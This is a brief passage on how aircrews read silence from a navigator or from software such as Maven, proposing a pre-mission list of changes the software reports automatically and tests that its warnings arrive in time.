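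The answer also affects how people interpret silence. If a good navigator hasn't mentioned the altitude limit, the pilot can reasonably assume that it hasn't changed. With software such as Maven, that assumption may be unfounded. To guard against this, a crew could list before a mission which changes the software will report automatically and which it will report only on request. Testers would have to make each change in the automatic group and check whether the warning arrives in time.
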